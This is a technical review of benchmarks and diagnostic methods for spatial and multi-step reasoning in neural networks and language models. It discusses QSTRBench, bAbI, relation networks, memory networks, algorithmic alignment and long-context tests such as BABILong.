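QSTRBench has 1,806 questions, posed without stories, on nine formal systems for describing positions, regions and times. Cohn and Blackwell ask for the converse of a relation, the composition of two relations, and a relation's neighbors, which are the relations that could come next if the objects moved or changed shape gradually. The compass-direction system leaves distances unknown, so a composition can have several answers. If $x$ is due north of $y$ and $y$ is due south of $z$, then $x$ may be north of $z$, south of it or in the same place, and a model must name all three. On StepGame's grid, every step has the same length, so the only answer would be "overlap".

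GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, scored highest, with 92% when set to reason at length. It got every compass question right, as did Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nearly all the models, including much weaker ones, got every question about compass converses right. Cohn and Blackwell think this may reflect how often opposite directions appear in training text. The models tended to use more output tokens on diagonal directions, and Cohn and Blackwell suggest that a diagonal works like a composition of two simple directions. This resembles Lee and colleagues' explanation, but token counts are only indirect evidence for it.

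The amount of reasoning a model writes out can matter more than its version number. GPT-5.1 scored 22% using an average of 24 tokens per question, while its predecessor GPT-5 scored 90% using 4,149. A language model's score is therefore hard to interpret without the reasoning setting. The published tests don't cover models released after late 2025.

### What training on StepGame transfers

A model that can combine directions should still be able to do so when the questions are worded differently. In *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?*, Andreakis, Blackwell and colleagues (2026) trained the one-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 1B on StepGame questions with one or two steps. They then tested it on 5,760 questions, such as which direction the lake is from someone walking south along its east shore.

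The untrained model scored 4.4%, below the chance level of 12.5%, mostly because it repeated a direction from the question. Training on StepGame raised this to 9.0%, or to 14.4% when only errors on the answer counted in training. The test is harsh, because StepGame has no shores or boundaries and the lake questions involve no chain of relations. Still, the low scores show that training on StepGame did not give this model a general ability to reason about direction.

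After fine-tuning on about 78% of the lake questions and their variants, the model scored 100% on the whole set, so it was large enough for the task. But another copy, trained only on the lake question, scored 0% on questions about the sea around an island, where the correct direction is reversed. It had learned a shortcut based on the sentence pattern.

Other work looks for spatial representations inside the models. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on both images and text. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal states for image and text inputs, then removed that component while the model answered text-only questions. In Chameleon-7B, accuracy fell by 27.6 points on a grid-navigation task and rose by 5.6 points on true-or-false logic expressions. Accuracy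 also fell on bAbI and StepGame questions but hardly changed on a broad knowledge test.

Removing the same component from LLaMA-7B, a text-only model, lowered navigation accuracy by only 2 points. Training on images can therefore change how a model answers written spatial questions. The effect was less selective in another model, BAGEL, where a similar removal also lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 53.6 points. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the models build anything like a picture of the scene.

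### Checks for a positional score

Testers can check whether a network handles converse relations without new software. In the story of the pink rectangle, they can rewrite the first sentence as "The pink rectangle is below the triangle", or change the question to whether the blue square is to the left of the pink rectangle. Neither change should affect the answer, which is yes. They should also ask whether the pink rectangle is to the left of the blue square, to which the correct answer is no. Without this question, a network that always answers yes would pass.

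If a story counts as solved only when all four versions are answered correctly, the chance level falls from 50% to about 6%, which makes a real but weak ability much easier to see. Rajpal and colleagues use a similar comparison of flipped questions as one sign that a language model's answer is unreliable.

A tester should measure chain length by the number of links between the two entities in the question, not by the number of sentences in the story. Adding distractor sentences to stories with short chains keeps story length constant as chain length varies. If errors at each step are independent, accuracy should decline smoothly as chains get longer. A network that is 95% reliable per step would answer about 60% of ten-step questions correctly. A sudden drop just beyond the longest training chain suggests that the network learned something specific to the lengths in its training data.

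Task 17 has no long chains, but its questions fall into three groups: those that one sentence answers directly, those that combine two sentences in the same dimension, and those that mix vertical and horizontal relations. Lee and colleagues' explanation predicts failure mainly in the mixed group. A network that also fails to combine two sentences in the same dimension lacks something more basic.

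Supplying coordinates removes the need to combine relations. In the first story, the pink rectangle could be at (0, 0), the triangle at (0, 1) and the blue square at (−1, 1). If a language model's accuracy rises with coordinates but not with triples, it can compare positions but has trouble working them out. If accuracy stays low with coordinates, the model has trouble with the comparison or the answer format. A network trained only on bAbI has had no numbers in its training data, so the tester has to train a fresh copy on stories in coordinate form. That copy should learn the comparison easily, because each question depends on just two numbers.

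## What a failed task shows about missing mechanisms

Weston and colleagues wanted a failed bAbI task to point to a missing skill, much as a failed software test points to a faulty function. On this reasoning, a network that fails path-finding lacks a mechanism for finding paths. The inference works for software because a programmer wrote the function that the test runs. A neural network has to learn a path-finding mechanism through training, which can fail to produce one even when the network's design allows it.

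Saying that a network lacks a mechanism for an operation can mean that no setting of its weights would let it carry out that operation, or only that the weights it learned in training do not. The first claim is stronger because it covers every possible setting, so one successful run refutes it, while failed runs can only make it more plausible.

Occasionally a network's design is enough to explain why it fails a task. The original memory network can output only one word, so no weights would let it answer "north, north". But most failures have several possible explanations.

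### Rival readings of a failure

A network may fail a task because training did not find a solution that the network could represent. The DNC's average error on path-finding was far above the pass mark, but its best run passed with the same design. On induction, every ordinary DNC run failed, but Franke and colleagues' version learned the task after they trained it on rewritten stories.

A network may also represent the right answer internally but fail to output it. For example, probes can recover the correct count from the activations of language models that answer wrongly. The published bAbI scores cannot show whether this happened in the older networks, because they measure only the final answer.

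Finally, the task may be faulty. According to *Multi-layer Relation Networks*, about 6% of the task 16 stories support more than one answer, and the marked answer is not always the one with the most evidence. A network that reasoned perfectly but chose at random between two colors in those stories would score about 97%. Three relation networks, described below, scored 97.0%, 97.4% and 97.9%. The logic systems limited to a single rule scored 93.6%, as expected if they got nearly all the ambiguous questions wrong. This much ambiguity can affect whether a network near the pass mark passes if it has not learned the benchmark's convention, but it can't explain an error of 50%.

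### Changing one component

If a network fails a task because it lacks a mechanism, adding that mechanism should fix the failure. Sukhbaatar and colleagues obtained the best-known result of this kind by enlarging their end-to-end memory network and applying a ReLU to its state after each hop. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces every negative number with zero. The table gives errors with 10,000 training questions per task.

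| Version | Training | Induction (%) | Positional (%) | Path-finding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, vectors of 20 numbers | separate | 0.4 | 40.7 | 66.5 |
| Vectors of 100 numbers, ReLU, same sentence vectors at every hop | separate | 51.8 | 18.6 | 2.3 |
| Standard, vectors of 50 numbers | joint | 0.4 | 41.7 | 73.3 |
| Vectors of 50 numbers, same sentence vectors at every hop | joint | 49.2 | 40.0 | 89.5 |

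Path-finding improves and induction gets worse between the first two rows, but three things changed at once: the size, the ReLU and the sharing of sentence vectors across hops. In the last two rows, sharing alone ruins induction, so the ReLU need not be responsible for that loss. Sharing also makes path-finding worse, so the improvement there must come from the ReLU, the larger size or both. Sukhbaatar and colleagues call the combination of ReLU and larger size crucial for the two tasks, but their table has no row with only one of these changes.

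A small calculation shows why a ReLU could help. Suppose a story states that the triangle is above or below the square, and the question is whether it is above or below. The answer is yes when the two directions agree. Without a ReLU, the network adds what it read to the question vector, and the readout scores the sum. Let the sentence contribute $s_+$ to the score for "yes" if it contains "above" and $s_-$ if it contains "below", and let the question contribute $t_+$ or $t_-$ in the same way. Correct answers require

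$$s_+ + t_+ > 0, \qquad s_- + t_- > 0, \qquad s_+ + t_- < 0, \qquad s_- + t_+ < 0$$

Adding the first two conditions makes the sum of all four numbers positive, and adding the last two makes the same sum negative, so no values work. With a ReLU the problem disappears. Represent "above" as $s = 1$ or $t = 1$ and "below" as $-1$. Then

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s+t) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-s-t) = |s+t|$$

is 2 when the directions agree and 0 when they differ.

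The standard network may still be capable of the comparison. Its match scores multiply the state by the sentence vectors, so its choice of sentence can depend on both the question and the story. It evidently uses this on task 6, where it must compare the place in a yes-or-no question with the place in a sentence and makes no errors. The ReLU provides a direct way to make a comparison that was awkward without it, and positional questions often require combining two sentences with the question.

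A cleaner experiment involves the relation network, which Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017) introduced in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*. It turns each sentence into a vector $o_i$, examines every pair of sentences together with the question $q$, and adds up the results:

$$\hat{a} = f\Big(\sum_{i,j} g(o_i, o_j, q)\Big)$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are ordinary multi-layer networks, and the same $g$ processes every pair. After joint training, the relation network passed eighteen tasks and failed only the one with two supporting facts and the one with three.

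In *Multi-layer Relation Networks*, adding a second layer fixed both failures. The first layer sums its results separately for each sentence, giving each sentence a new vector that includes its relations to the others. The second layer processes pairs of these vectors, so the network can combine more than two sentences without processing every triple.

| Task | One layer (%) | Two layers (%) |
|---|---|---|
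| 2: two supporting facts | 81.3 | 99.8 |
| 3: three supporting facts | 90.5 | 99.3 |
| 16: basic induction | 97.0 | 97.4 |
| 17: positional reasoning | 97.8 | 98.3 |
| 19: path-finding | 99.9 | 100 |

No other task changed by more than a point, as one would expect if the second layer supplied a specific missing operation. The comparison is not perfect, because the two-layer network trained for 6 million steps instead of 4 million and had a stronger penalty on large weights. Scores also vary between experiments. The original relation network got 91.9% on task 2 and 83.5% on task 3, so the one-layer copy was about 11 points worse on one task and 7 points better on the other.

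The number of supporting facts is a poor guide to the operations that a network needs. One layer sees only two sentences at a time, which could explain a failure on task 3 but not on task 2. It also passes induction, which needs three sentences. On task 2, the network may need other sentences to establish that a pair is still current, since a person can move or drop the object later. On induction, $g$ could combine "Brian is a frog" with "Brian is yellow" into "frogs are yellow", and $f$ could then look up the species of the animal in the question.

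Testing components one at a time can also miss a mechanism that needs two of them. Banino, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2020), in *MEMO*, gave networks pairs of images, such as A with B and B with C, and asked which of two images belonged with A. The correct answer, C, had never appeared beside A. Their network keeps the items within each stored fact separate and has a more powerful repeated read. Neither feature alone was enough for these questions, though neither was needed for questions about a pair the network had seen. An experimenter who added only one would have wrongly concluded that it was irrelevant.

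### Changing how a network writes to memory

*Metalearned Neural Memory* compares two networks that differ only in a learning rule. Each uses a small three-layer neural network as its memory. The main network reads by sending a key vector through the memory, which outputs a value vector. It writes by changing the memory's weights so that a given key will produce a new value.

One version writes by gradient descent. It measures the squared error $L$ between the memory's current output and the value to store, then moves the memory's weights $\phi$ a small step in the direction that reduces it:

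$$\phi \leftarrow \phi - \beta \nabla L$$

The other version learns its own rule. An extra network predicts what each layer's output should be, $z'$, and each layer corrects its weights $M$ from the difference between that prediction and its actual output $z$, without waiting for an error signal from the other layers:

$$M \leftarrow M - \beta (z - z')\, z_{\text{prev}}^\top$$

Here $z_{\text{prev}}$ is the output of the layer before. The table gives test errors for the best joint run of each version.

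| Task | Gradient writing (%) | Learned writing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3: three supporting facts | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 7: counting | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 16: basic induction | 51.2 | 0.7 |
| 17: positional reasoning | 0 | 0 |
| 19: path-finding | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The gradient version fails only induction, and this is unlikely to be bad luck. Its average error over all twenty tasks was 3.2% ± 0.5, and induction accounts for about 2.6 percentage points of that. A run that solved induction would probably have had an average error below 1%, which is more than four standard deviations from the mean.

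The network uses its writing rule whenever it reads a story, even during testing, so changing the rule changes how the network operates as well as how it trains. The result could therefore mean that gradient writing can't store the facts in the form that induction needs. However, gradient writing can store associations, since both versions solved a separate task that required storing pairs of matching letters and using them to translate new sequences.

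Always naming the most common color would also give an error of 51.2%, and one of the twelve runs with learned writing got stuck at that error too. It is more likely that the learned rule makes the real solution easier to reach in training. Training the gradient version on the rewritten induction stories would test this.

### Opposite profiles

Some failures could reflect harder tasks, but difficulty alone can't explain why two networks each pass a task the other fails. If the tasks lay on one scale of difficulty, the network that passed the harder task would also pass the easier one. Neuropsychologists call such opposite failures a double dissociation when they occur in patients with different brain injuries.

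The relation network does better than the DNC on induction but worse on the tasks with several supporting facts. The last column of the table is for a system that learns logic programs, discussed below. The scores are errors in percent, and the DNC's are from its best joint run.

| Task | Relation network | DNC | Logic-program learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2: two supporting facts | 8.1 | 0.4 | unsolved |
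| 3: three supporting facts | 16.5 | 1.8 | unsolved |
| 7: counting | under 5 | 0.6 | 0, with an added rule |
| 16: basic induction | 2.1 | 55.1 | 0 |
| 17: positional reasoning | under 5 | 12.0 | 2.2, after a change to the set-up |
| 19: path-finding | under 5 | 3.9 | 0 |

Santoro and colleagues used a single seed, while the DNC's scores are the best of 20 runs. The relation network also received only the last 20 sentences of each story, already separated, whereas the DNC read word by word. Cutting off long stories could have caused the failure on task 3, but the two-layer relation network used the same limit and scored 99.3%.

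The pattern shows that neither task is harder in general, but not why each network fails. The evidence from the second layer suggests that the relation network lacks an operation. The rewritten stories showed that training better explains the DNC's failure on induction.

### A learner that searches for rules

Borroto and colleagues' 2025 system has difficulty with different tasks because it learns differently. The language model Llama 3.3 70B translates each sentence into a logical statement. When the system answers a training question wrongly, a program called ILASP searches for the shortest set of logical rules that accounts for the examples so far. A logic solver then applies those rules to new stories.

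With 1,000 training questions per task, the system solved fifteen tasks without human help, including induction and path-finding. Learning took 40 seconds on average. The system answered all the induction questions correctly despite the ambiguous stories, perhaps because it collects every answer that its rules support.

ILASP failed on task 2, two supporting facts, although most memory networks do better on this task than on path-finding. Path-finding uses relations that the story states directly, such as "north of". For task 2, the system has to learn several unstated ideas together, including that a person who travels to a room is then in it, and that an object moves with whoever carries it. Each extra idea multiplies the number of candidate rules. In an example from Borroto and colleagues, two simple statements allow more than a dozen rules, and 13 rules can form $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ different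 programs. On task 5, which has givers, receivers and objects, ILASP couldn't list the candidates in a reasonable time.

Counting is the clearest case of a missing mechanism. ILASP can't learn rules that count the members of a set, so Borroto and colleagues added one by hand that defines the number of items a person carries. With that rule, the system learned the rest in about 46 seconds, including what makes a person start or stop carrying an item, and its accuracy was 100%.

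Positional reasoning failed for a different reason. Logic programs can express the natural rules, but searching for them took too much computation. These rules are recursive, meaning that they refer to themselves. For example, X is above Y if X is above some Z that is above Y. Borroto and colleagues therefore changed the set-up to allow rules without recursion. The resulting solution scored 97.8%, although they note that it does not generalize as the recursive one would.

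### Algorithmic alignment

The comparison of learners suggests that a task is easy when the learner's structure suits the steps of a solution. In *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2019) formalized this idea as algorithmic alignment.

They treat a network as a set of $n$ modules, the smaller networks inside it. Suppose that replacing each module with a function $f_i$ makes the whole network compute the correct answer. The sample complexity $C(f_i, \epsilon, \delta)$ is the number of training examples a module needs to learn $f_i$ so that, with probability greater than $1-\delta$, its error is below $\epsilon$. The network aligns with the task at level $M$ if

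$$n \cdot \max_i C(f_i, \epsilon, \delta) \leq M$$

A small $M$ means that the network can solve the task with few modules, each of which has something easy to learn.

Finding the cheapest route through a graph is a good example. The standard Bellman-Ford algorithm repeatedly updates the cost of reaching each point $u$ from the costs of reaching its neighbors:

$$d_k(u) = \min_v \{ d_{k-1}(v) + \text{cost}(v,u) \}$$

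A graph neural network also repeatedly updates each object's vector using the vectors of all the other objects. It has to learn only one update because its structure supplies the repetition, whereas a plain network that takes all the objects in one long input has to learn the whole sequence of updates.

For the sum of squared differences between all pairs of $\ell$ objects, the upper bound on the number of examples needed is on the order of $\ell^2$ times greater for a plain network than for a graph network. With 25 objects, that is a factor of about 625. Santoro and colleagues had earlier argued informally for the relation network, which resembles a graph network with one round of updates, on the grounds that a plain network would have to learn the same comparison separately for every pair.

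Xu and colleagues tested plain networks, graph networks and Deep Sets on four kinds of task. Deep Sets process each object separately and add up the results.

| Task | What an exact algorithm does | Poorly aligned network | Well-aligned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the highest and lowest value among 25 treasures | Checks each object | Plain network, 9% | Deep Sets, 96% |
| Colors of the two treasures farthest apart | Compares all pairs | Deep Sets, 21% | Graph network, over 90% |
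| Cheapest way to reach and defeat a monster | Updates costs repeatedly | Graph network with under four rounds, fails | Graph network with four rounds, 94% |
| Whether any subset of numbers adds up to zero | Checks every subset | Graph network, fails | Network built to examine every subset, 98% |

Xu and colleagues tuned every network until it fitted its training data perfectly, so the differences come from how the networks handle new examples. They also proved that a plain network can represent everything a graph network can, so a lack of capacity isn't the cause. When they sorted the treasures by value, the plain network's accuracy rose from 9% to 100%. Sorting reduces the task to subtracting the first value from the last.

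On the monster task, four rounds were enough even though Bellman-Ford needs seven, and seven rounds reached only 95% accuracy. Xu and colleagues explain this with an algorithm that works from both ends of the route and joins the two halves. So a network may have enough hops even when the most obvious algorithm needs more.

The theory helps explain several bAbI results. In the path-finding task, two sentences that mention the same room give a two-move route. A relation network examines every pair of sentences, so its success on this task is unsurprising. Counting needs a sum, but a memory network's softmax read takes a weighted average, so counting is awkward for the network to learn.

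The proof, however, assumes that the modules learn one after another and that each has its own correct outputs to learn from. This resembles strong supervision more than ordinary training from question-answer pairs. It also assumes that small changes in a module's inputs or training data have limited effects. Xu and colleagues observed the same pattern when they trained whole networks at once, but left the proof for that case to future work. *Theory of Graph Neural Networks*, a 2022 survey, likewise describes the result as holding in a simplified setting.

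The guarantee gives a number of examples that is enough under those assumptions, but it doesn't show that a poorly aligned network must fail. Finding the best alignment is generally hard, so an analyst who finds only a bad one may have overlooked a better one.

The theory covers only exact algorithms with a clear structure, so it excludes shortcuts. This matters on induction, where naming the most common color is simpler to compute than the correct chain of reasoning. Good alignment also doesn't guarantee success on longer stories. *Reasoning Algorithmically in Graph Neural Networks* (2024) notes that networks with ReLUs tend to extrapolate linearly outside the range of their training data, which is wrong for many algorithms.

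### From a low score to a probable cause

The tests above are easiest to interpret when the cheap ones come first, because a faulty answer file or an unlucky seed can imitate a missing mechanism. For a network that has failed a task, a tester can proceed as follows:

1. Read a sample of wrong answers and run a hand-written solver on the same questions. If the network gives correct answers in the wrong form, or its errors are concentrated in ambiguous stories, the task or the scoring is at fault.
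2. Compare the score with chance and with the scores of networks that see only the question or only the story. If it matches a known shortcut, retrain on stories where the shortcut fails. Success there means that the design was adequate.
3. Train more seeds. If any run passes, the network can represent a solution and the problem is unreliable training. Ten failures are weak evidence of the opposite. Even ruling out a success rate of one in ten, at the usual 5% level, takes 29 straight failures.
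4. Compare training accuracy with test accuracy. If the network answers the training questions correctly but not the test questions, it needs more examples or a better-aligned design. If it fails both, look for a problem with optimization or capacity.
5. Freeze the network and retrain only the readout. A large improvement means that the answer was present but not expressed.
6. Supply the intermediate steps, for example by marking the supporting facts. If the network now passes, it has the necessary operations, and ordinary training did not find how to use them.
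7. Add the suspected mechanism and change nothing else. As a control, train a network of the same size without it. If only the network with the mechanism passes, and the other tasks barely change, a missing mechanism is the most probable cause.

Only reasoning from a network's design can show that no weights would work, as with the one-word memory network. If adding a component doesn't fix the failure, the tester should try plausible combinations before rejecting it, because two components may work only together.

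Diagnosing the standard end-to-end network's 66.5% error on path-finding takes most of these steps. The task is sound, since a hand-written solver gets every question right. The network's accuracy of 33.5% is above the 21% that another network got from the story alone. Its score is the best of ten runs, so one unlucky seed isn't the cause. Ten times as much training data lowered the error only from 82.8% to 66.5%, and a related network trained with marked facts still had an error of 31.9%. The larger network with a ReLU passed, so the cause is probably how the standard network combines what it reads. Testing the larger vectors and the ReLU separately would show which was missing.

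The larger network's 51.8% error on induction matches the color shortcut, so its diagnosis differs at step 2. The next test is to retrain the network on the rewritten stories. If it failed those too, the shared sentence vectors would be the first component to change.

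## What a passed task shows about multi-step reasoning

Passing a bAbI task shows that a network reasoned in several steps only if no simpler method reaches the pass mark on the same questions. For some tasks, a simpler method does. On agents' motivations, a model that saw the story but not the question scored 100%. A pass can also reflect a real skill that works only on stories like those in the training data. Several checks can expose one problem or the other.

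### Solving bAbI in one step

Palm, Paquet and Winther (2017) found in *Recurrent Relational Networks* that a network they had designed for many steps of reasoning could solve the bAbI tasks with a single step. Shi and colleagues cited this finding when they argued for StepGame.

Their network turns each of the last 20 sentences of a story into a vector $x_j$. At each step it computes a message for every pair of sentences, adds up the messages for each sentence, and uses the total to update that sentence's vector. If the network stops after one step, the calculation is

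$$m_j = \sum_i f(x_i, x_j, q), \qquad h_j = g(x_j, m_j), \qquad \hat{a} = r\Big(\sum_j h_j\Big)$$

where $q$ is the question and $f$, $g$ and $r$ are small learned networks.

Palm and colleagues trained 15 copies of their network jointly on all twenty tasks, with 10,000 questions per task. Each copy took three steps and gave an answer after each one. Thirteen of the 15 passed all twenty tasks. The mean error was 0.48% after the first step and 0.46% after both the second and the third, so the last two steps barely improved accuracy.

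Palm and colleagues suggest that the network may exploit superficial patterns in the stories, or that it may encode all the relevant relations in the 128 numbers of the final sum and leave the rest of the reasoning to $r$. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The equations suggest that one step can also combine several facts. In the induction story about Greg the frog, the vector for "Brian is a frog" can receive messages from "Greg is a frog", which names the same species, and from "Brian is yellow", which names the same animal. The function $g$ can then combine all three sentences into the answer. The original relation network adds up its pairs for the whole story at once and doesn't collect messages separately for each sentence, which may be why it needed a second layer for tasks 2 and 3. The one-step result therefore doesn't prove that the network used a shortcut,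 but it does show that passing bAbI is no evidence that a network can repeat a reasoning step many times.

Palm and colleagues showed that the additional steps matter on problems with longer chains. They built a dataset to test this, Pretty-CLEVR, in which each scene contains eight colored shapes. A question names one shape and asks which shape is a given number of jumps away, where each jump goes to the nearest shape not yet visited. A one-step relation network handled one jump but did much worse on longer chains. The four-step network generally did well when it had at least as many steps as the question had jumps. On the hardest Sudoku puzzles, a one-step version solved none, while a version trained with 32 steps solved 94.1%, or 96.6% when run for 64 steps.

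Even Pretty-CLEVR had shortcuts. Questions with six or seven jumps were easier than those with four or five, probably because the last shapes reached tend to be isolated ones at the edge of the scene.

A tester can repeat the experiment on any network that works in steps by training it to answer after each step and recording the accuracy each time. The result depends on how much the network can do in one step. The end-to-end memory network, whose hops are much simpler, needed all three for induction. If a network's first answers are as accurate as its last, it doesn't need repeated steps for the test questions, and the tester needs longer chains to find out whether it can take repeated steps.

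### Stories that mix skills

Each bAbI task isolates one skill, so a network can pass all of them without combining skills. In *Dyna-bAbI*, Tamari, Richardson and colleagues (2022) wrote a new story generator to test whether networks can combine them. They trained networks on the original tasks and tested them on stories that use the same skills in combinations missing from the training data. For example, one training task covers the movement of objects and another covers pronouns, while a test question requires tracking an object whose carrier is referred to only as "he".

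The table gives accuracy on the original test questions and then on the mixed ones. The entity network and STM, another network with a memory, learned only from bAbI stories. RoBERTa and T5 are language models already trained on large amounts of ordinary text.

| Tasks in the mix | Entity network (%) | STM (%) | RoBERTa (%) | T5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.0 → 72.0 | 99.9 → 67.6 | 100 → 98.7 | 99.9 → 98.1 |
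| 7 | 96.8 → 22.2 | 99.4 → 26.7 | 100 → 57.7 | 99.8 → 49.6 |
| 12 | 96.2 → 32.0 | 99.3 → 35.7 | not tested | 99.5 → 67.4 |

On the seven-task mix, the entity network scores not far above the 17% expected from guessing among six rooms. Some of the loss is probably because the mixed stories are longer, averaging 20 sentences against 13.5 in the training data, and need more supporting facts per question. The two-task mix is a fairer comparison because its questions need nearly the same number of supporting facts as those in the training data. The two memory networks still lost 27 and 32 points on it, while the pretrained models lost less than two.

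Tamari and colleagues then tried to improve T5's accuracy by changing its training data. Adding questions about the locations of people and objects tripled the seven-task training set to about 190,000 questions and raised accuracy on the mixed stories from 49.6% to 71.6%. Training on only 17,000 questions, with simple and complex ones about equally common, raised it to 95.8%. On the twelve-task mix, T5 trained on this smaller set reached 84.8% overall but only 81.2% on questions with three or more supporting facts. Much of T5's difficulty therefore came from the original training data, where most questions need only one or two facts.

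T5's errors also depended on the form of the question. In one printed example, it gave a person's location correctly but answered "maybe" when asked whether the person was there. Another sentence in the story used "either ... or" about someone else's location, which probably caused the error. A tester can check for this in any story by asking for the same fact in two ways and counting the story as solved only if both answers are right.

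Counting held up better than most skills in the mixed stories. Tamari and colleagues suggest that simple counting rules are enough, because the stories always state when an object changes hands. Their twelve tasks leave out induction, positional reasoning and path-finding, so a high score on the mix is no evidence about those three.

The mixed stories also predict performance on real text better than the original tasks do. Across 20 question-answering models, accuracy on the seven-task mix correlated at 0.92 with accuracy on SQuAD, a test based on Wikipedia articles. For the original tasks in that mix, the correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.08.

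### Where the attention falls

A memory network's attention weights show which sentences it reads at each hop, and can reveal that it got the right answer for the wrong reason. *Exploiting Attention to Reveal Shortcomings in Memory Models* (Burns, Nematzadeh and colleagues, 2018) uses these weights to explain a puzzling result on questions about beliefs.

The stories follow a classic psychology experiment in which someone moves the milk and Sally may or may not know about it. She sees it happen in the true-belief story and is out of the room in the false-belief story. In the third story, she finds out where the milk went, but Anne doesn't know that she has. The correct answer to each question is either the milk's first location or its second.

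| Question | True belief | False belief | Second-order false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where will Sally look for the milk? | second | first | second |
| Where does Sally think that Anne searches for the milk? | second | first | first |

The best three-hop end-to-end memory network succeeded on the second question and failed on the first, although the second should be harder because it concerns a belief about someone else's belief. Its average attention weights showed that, on the second question, it attended to sentences such as "Sally exited the kitchen". The word "exited" is absent from the true-belief stories and present in the other two types, so the network could answer correctly by detecting that word, without representing anyone's beliefs. The first question offers no such cue, because its answer differs between the two story types that contain "exited".

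To test this explanation, Burns and colleagues changed the marked answer for false-belief stories to the second location. The networks then answered all the first-order questions correctly. This fits the explanation but is a mild test, since after the change the marked answer to a first-order question is the second location in every story. A stronger test would change the answers to the harder question so that "exited" no longer predicts them. If the explanation is right, the networks should then fail.

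The same inspection works on bAbI, where a tester can calculate what share of the weight falls on the marked supporting facts among correctly answered questions. On induction, that share should be high for a network that follows the chain and about a quarter for one that weighs the four color sentences equally. A high share does not establish good reasoning, because a network can still combine the correct facts badly.

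### Longer stories

Adding irrelevant text to a story does not change the answer or the supporting facts. For *BABILong*, Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues (2024) scattered bAbI sentences, in their original order, through book text, up to a total of 10 million tokens. They tested 34 language models on the first three tasks and counted accuracy above 85% as satisfactory, a lower threshold than the bAbI pass mark.

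Models handled fact lookup at longer input lengths than the other tasks. Most did well up to about 4,000 tokens, GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-70B up to 16,000, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen-2.5-70B up to 64,000. With two supporting facts, only GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 85%, and only without padding. With three supporting facts, no model reached 80%.

Hengle, Bajpai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs reason over extended multilingual contexts?*, built a similar benchmark, MLRBench, in seven languages. They padded the stories with passages that GPT-4 had written to resemble the bAbI sentences, and tested one model, Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives its accuracy in English at two lengths, both when it wrote out its reasoning and when it saw a few worked examples.

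| Skill | Written reasoning, 16,000 tokens (%) | Written reasoning, 128,000 (%) | Examples, 16,000 (%) | Examples, 128,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 76 | 42 | 69 | 62 |
| Yes-no questions | 77 | 56 | 81 | 55 |
| Relations between people or places | 66 | 26 | 60 | 46 |
| Chains of facts | 30 | 8 | 21 | 8 |
| Counting | 34 | 12 | 22 | 20 |
| Lists | 34 | 28 | 44 | 44 |

Scores on counting and on chains of facts were already low at 16,000 tokens, and with written reasoning both fell by about two thirds or more by 128,000. Fact lookup scores fell by less than half, or very little when the model was given examples. Small samples make the finer differences unreliable. The scores on counting and lists are all even percentages, which is consistent with 50 questions per cell, and a score of 34% on 50 questions has a standard error of nearly 7 points.

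Hengle and colleagues translated the stories by machine, which also weakens comparisons between languages. In their printed example, the sentence in which Daniel picks up the football means in Spanish that he learned to play football there. In a counting story, such a mistake would remove an object from the total. Accuracy on the longest texts averaged 47% in English and 28% in Chinese, but translation could account for some of that gap.

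A drop in accuracy on padded stories can mean that the model no longer finds the facts or that it can't combine them. Giving it only the supporting facts marked in the bAbI files is a more reliable way to tell which than giving it the sentences that a search tool judges relevant, because the tool may miss facts too. The better of the two search tools that Hengle and colleagues tried retrieved only 44% of the relevant sentences from the longest texts when it could return 100 sentences. Kuratov and colleagues point out that, for a question about the milk, a search easily finds the sentence in which Mary got it but not the one in which she later went to the hallway.

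### Renamed rooms and marked facts

Networks trained on padded stories can handle texts much longer than those they trained on. Kuratov and colleagues trained a recurrent memory transformer (RMT), which reads a text in segments and passes a small memory from one to the next, on texts of up to 16,000 tokens. It kept high accuracy on fact lookup at 10 million tokens. But its performance depended on familiar vocabulary. Das, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Can Memory-Augmented Language Models Generalize on Reasoning-in-a-Haystack Tasks?*, replaced the six rooms in the bAbI test stories with new places, such as a library for the office and a cafe for the kitchen. Even without padding, a version of RMT trained on BABILong scored only 12.4% on fact lookup and 1.6% on task 2, which has two supporting facts.

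Das and colleagues developed MemReasoner, a language model that stores each sentence as a vector in a separate memory, records the order of the sentences and reads from the memory repeatedly. They also trained larger versions of RMT and Mamba on the original task 2, without padding, and varied the share of MemReasoner's training questions that had marked supporting facts.

| Network | Questions with marked facts | Original rooms (%) | New rooms (%) |
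|---|---|---|---|
| RMT | none | 97.5 | 0.6 |
| Mamba | none | 95 | 34.5 |
| MemReasoner | none | 39.5 | 20.7 |
| MemReasoner | 1% | 74.4 | 49.6 |
| MemReasoner | all | 99.6 | 63.9 |

RMT and Mamba both pass the original task, but without learning a skill that carries over to new rooms such as a library. RMT's 0.6% is far below what guessing among six places would give, so it was probably still answering with the old rooms. For MemReasoner with 1% of the facts marked, the paper's text gives 64.9% on new rooms.

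When trained without marked facts, MemReasoner fails because it often goes wrong at the second hop. Training on final answers alone evidently gave it too little information about which sentence to read next. Marking the facts for 1% of the training questions nearly doubled its accuracy. Marking facts also improved its performance on new rooms, though it still lost 36 points there when all the facts were marked.

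Comparing training with and without marks is most informative when the tester also changes the test stories. If a network passes the original task either way but does much better on changed stories after training with marks, the version trained without marks probably passed by a route other than the intended chain. Mamba shows a modest version of this pattern. Its score on new rooms rose from 34.5% to 45.2% when it trained on all the marks. RMT gained nothing, so marks do not guarantee the intended reasoning.

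A network can also learn to use a fixed number of hops. MemReasoner, trained on two-hop questions (task 2) with all the supporting facts marked, scored only 56% on one-hop fact lookup (task 1). RMT, also trained on task 2, scored 100% on task 1. A network that has learned to follow a chain of facts should also be able to follow shorter ones.

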